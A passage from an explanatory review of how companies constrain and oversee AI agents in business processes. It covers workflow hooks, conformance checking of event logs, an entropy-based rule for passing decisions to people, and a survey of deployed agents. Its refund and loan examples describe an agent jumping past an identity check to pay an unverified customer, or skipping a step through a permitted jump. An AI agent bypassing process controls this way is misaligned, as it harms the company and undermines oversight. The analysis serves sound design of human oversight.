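Fournier and Limonad claim that the permitted activities and their order "cannot be violated" because the engine runs the flowchart. This is true of task order if the company uses only the task and branch levels. A soundness check already treats every exclusive split as a free choice, so its result holds whichever arrow an agent picks.

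Hooks, by contrast, can let a case take a path that isn't in the flowchart. Applicant 4321 went from an approved credit decision to the rejection task, though no arrow in the loan flowchart leads from one to the other. The harm is small in this example because the hook is on the approval arrow and only two tasks remain. The agent can turn an approval into a rejection or end the case, but it cannot give a loan to an applicant who was rejected at the credit decision.

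In the refund process, a badly placed hook could do much more damage. Suppose the company runs the identity check (V) and evidence collection (E) in parallel and puts a hook on the arrow into V. The agent decides that a regular customer needs no check and jumps to the payment (P). If the engine simply moves the token there, the company pays an unverified customer. The case also deadlocks, because when E finishes, its token waits at the parallel join for a second token that never arrives. Both failures occur even though the flowchart is sound and the agent's jump is permitted.

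The list of permissions gives less protection than it seems to. The loan process prohibits SKIP_NODE but permits SKIP_TO, so an agent can still skip a step by jumping to the one after it. Another weakness is that the software replaces a prohibited choice with a default action, which in the paper's example is CONTINUE. If an agent tried to stop applicant 4321's loan with SKIP_NODE, the case would move on to the loan task. At a hook meant to prevent something, passing the case to a person would be a safer default.

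A company could find many of these problems in advance by adding each permitted jump to the flowchart as an extra arrow and running the soundness check again. The loan process needs one such arrow and stays sound. In the refund process, this check would reveal the deadlock, and a separate check of the rule "V before P" would reveal the wrong payment.

This doesn't work for ADD_NODE, because nobody knows in advance which task the agent will insert. ADEPT handled such changes by testing each one as it arose, including whether the new task would have the data it needed. The only restriction Fournier and Limonad describe is that agents may not add or remove steps that have already started. With hooks, the engine therefore guarantees that every departure from the process passes through it and leaves a record. This is useful to an auditor but weaker than a guarantee about the order of steps.

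*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design from the software company Semtation. Agents work only inside tasks, and ordinary BPMN conditions choose the branches, so the tasks follow the order in the diagram. But an agent inside a task can call other agents and start other processes. If the agent that assesses receipts can start a payment process, it can pay a customer before the main flowchart reaches P. The company running the process therefore has to restrict each agent's tools as well as the order of the tasks.

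### Event logs and conformance checking

These designs leave the company to decide where agents should have a choice, and records of past work can help with that decision. The records from many cases form an event log, which often also shows which person or system did each step. Most organisations that run their work through software already have such a log.

Conformance checking is the usual way to compare a log with a process model. In a simple version, software replays each trace in the model and notes any step the model does not allow. Suppose the log contains 100 refund claims: 70 with the trace V, E, P, N; 20 with E, V, P, N; and 10 with V, P, N. The software can replay the first 90 in the flowchart with parallel checks. In the other ten, it stops at P because the join requires E, which is missing from the trace.

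The same ten claims would pass under the two Declare rules, "V before P" and "every P is followed by N". Conformance checking therefore measures agreement with a particular model. The model should change if the ten customers were regulars whose evidence nobody needed, but if clerks forgot the evidence, the way they work should change instead. The result also depends on having a log that records what actually happened, which the printing company did not have.

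### Measuring how much past cases can support

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) use event logs to assess, before a company deploys an agent, where past cases give enough guidance for the agent to act alone. Their method needs no process model.

It begins by dividing the log into states. A state combines the latest activity with some context, such as the size of the claim and whether a person or a system did the work. For each state *s*, the software counts how often it occurred, N(s), and how often each next activity *a* followed, N(s, a). The estimated probability of that next activity is

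p(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

Suppose the refund log has two states, each with 100 past decisions. After collecting evidence for a small claim, clerks paid 90 times and referred the claim to the fraud team 10 times. For a large claim, they paid 50 times, referred 25 times and refused 25 times.

Coverage is about how many examples the log contains. Pal and Bhattacharya set a minimum number, τ, and calculate what share of all decisions belongs to combinations of state and next activity with fewer examples than that. They call this share the blind mass:

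B(τ) = (decisions in combinations where N(s, a) < τ) / (all decisions)

With τ = 50, the rare combinations are the 10 referrals of small claims, and the 25 referrals and 25 refusals of large claims. The blind mass is 60 of the 200 decisions, or 30%.

Variation is about how much the next step differed in the same state. The measure is Shannon entropy, in bits:

H(s) = −Σ p(a | s) × log₂ p(a | s)

For the large claims, log₂ 0.5 is −1 and log₂ 0.25 is −2, so

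H = (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5 bits

The entropy for small claims is about 0.47 bits. It would be 0 if clerks always did the same thing, and 2 bits if they chose equally often among four options.

A third measure, w(s), rises from 0 to 1 with the logarithm of the average amount of money at stake in a state. If the highest average were €1 million, a limit of 0.6 would include every state with an average above about €4,000.

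The agent must pass a decision to a person if any of three conditions holds:

- The state has too few examples: N(s) < τ.
- The next step varied too much: H(s) > h₀.
- Too much money is at stake: w(s) > w₀.

The coverage condition counts all examples of a state together, although Pal and Bhattacharya argue that combinations of state and next activity matter more. Both refund states pass with 100 examples each, even though the log contains only ten referrals of small claims.

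The same rule determines what oversight costs. If an agent's decision costs c_A, a person's decision costs c_H, and a case has T decisions on average, of which E go to a person, the average cost per case is

C = c_A × T + (c_H − c_A) × E

If a refund claim needs five decisions, and the agent makes three at €0.10 each and a person makes two at €4 each, the claim costs €8.30. The company can add a penalty for each wrong decision the agent makes alone.

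### A test on 251,734 purchases

Pal and Bhattacharya applied the method to a public log from a multinational company's purchasing department. The log covers the work from ordering goods to paying the supplier, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Defining each state by the latest activity alone gave 42 states. Adding the item type, the invoice-checking rule, the value, and whether a person or a system was acting raised the number to 668.

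Describing situations in more detail creates more states, with fewer examples of each. With a minimum of 1,000 examples per state, the blind mass rose from 3.2% with 42 states to 12.5% with 668. But the blind mass also depends on the minimum chosen. With a minimum of 50, which Pal and Bhattacharya used when deciding what to pass to a person, it was only 1.7% with 668 states.

Small amounts of variation add up over a case, so an agent can complete a smaller share of cases than of decisions without a person. With an entropy limit of 2 bits, an agent could take 72.2% of decisions alone, but only 49.6% of cases would run from start to finish without a person. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. Much of the increase from 1.5 to 2 bits came from a few points that most cases pass through, such as creating an order or recording an invoice.

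The researchers then simulated an agent that learned from the earliest 80% of cases and worked on the remaining 50,347. It always chose the most common next step for the current state unless the rule sent the decision to a person. The agent's decisions counted as correct if they matched what had happened next, and human decisions always counted as correct.

| Entropy limit | Agent's steps that were correct | Human decisions per case | Cases with no wrong step | Cases with no wrong step and no human |
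|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 63.7% | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

The table also suggests when a looser limit saves money. The test cases had about 5.5 decisions each. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits avoids about 1.1 human decisions per case but adds about 0.6 wrong steps, so the looser limit is cheaper only if a wrong step costs less than about twice what a human decision costs.

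Across the entropy limits they tested, Pal and Bhattacharya predicted the agent's accuracy from the earlier cases to within 3.4 percentage points on average. This shows that the purchasing process stayed fairly stable, but it shows little about AI agents, because the simulated agent was a table of frequencies with no language model. For large refund claims, the most common choice would match the clerks' decisions only half the time, and an agent that could read the receipt might do much better.

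Entropy also doesn't distinguish harmless variation from difficult decisions. If half the claims start with V and the other half with E, the first step has an entropy of 1 bit, even though either order is fine. The simulation would have counted an agent's step as wrong if it picked the other order. But a mistake that every clerk makes has an entropy of 0, and the method would let an agent repeat it.

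The method gives an agent the most freedom where one next step dominates, but an ordinary rule could often handle those steps. Its list of states where people chose different next steps may be more useful. In the purchasing log, these were mostly exceptions handled by people, such as changes to approvals (entropy of 3.19 bits) and cancelled goods receipts (2.96 bits). A company could examine what information people used in these states, then decide whether to write a clearer rule, place a hook there or leave the decision with a person.

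### What companies do with deployed agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, provide some evidence of how much freedom companies give agents. They ran an online survey from July to October 2025 and separately interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users.

The survey's best-known figure is that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Of the 306 valid responses, 86 described a system in production or a pilot, and only 60 of those answered the question about steps. Of these 60 systems, 28 took one to four steps and 13 took five to ten, which together make up the 68%. Another ten took tens of steps, and four had no explicit limit. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

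The abstract of *Measuring Agents in Production* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives 86 surveyed practitioners, but an ICML listing for another version of the study, titled *Characterizing Agents in Production*, gives 306. Both report the 68% without the number of people who answered that question.

A limit on the number of steps also doesn't fix their order. An agent limited to ten steps can still choose all ten, and a simple refund takes only four, so the agent could pay an unverified customer well within the limit.

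The interviews covered 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in final pilots. Sixteen of them followed a predefined workflow. For example, one insurance AI agent always looks up the customer's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. Within each stage it can make its own decisions, such as whether a case needs a person. This is close to the task level of CUGA FLO.

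Only one of the 20 systems let its agents explore freely. That system ran in an isolated test environment, and automated checks examined its output before anyone used it. Six teams limited their agents to reading data. One of these agents investigates technical incidents, writes a report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. An agent like this can have a lot of freedom to plan, because a bad plan has no effect unless a person acts on it.

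The teams said they limited steps because the problems were complex, agents planned unpredictably, and long runs took time. Systems not yet deployed tended to take more steps. Teams may tighten the limits before release, or more restricted designs may be more likely to be released. The survey covered each system at only one point in time, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

Pan and colleagues deliberately studied deployed agents and found many respondents through professional networks and events at Berkeley. They did not compare these systems with failed ones, so their results show what working teams chose, but not whether tight limits made the agents succeed. The answers also predate the models of 2026. Several teams were already testing agents that choose their own next steps, and four of the 20 systems used an agent to divide requests among specialised agents, so later deployments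 may allow more freedom.
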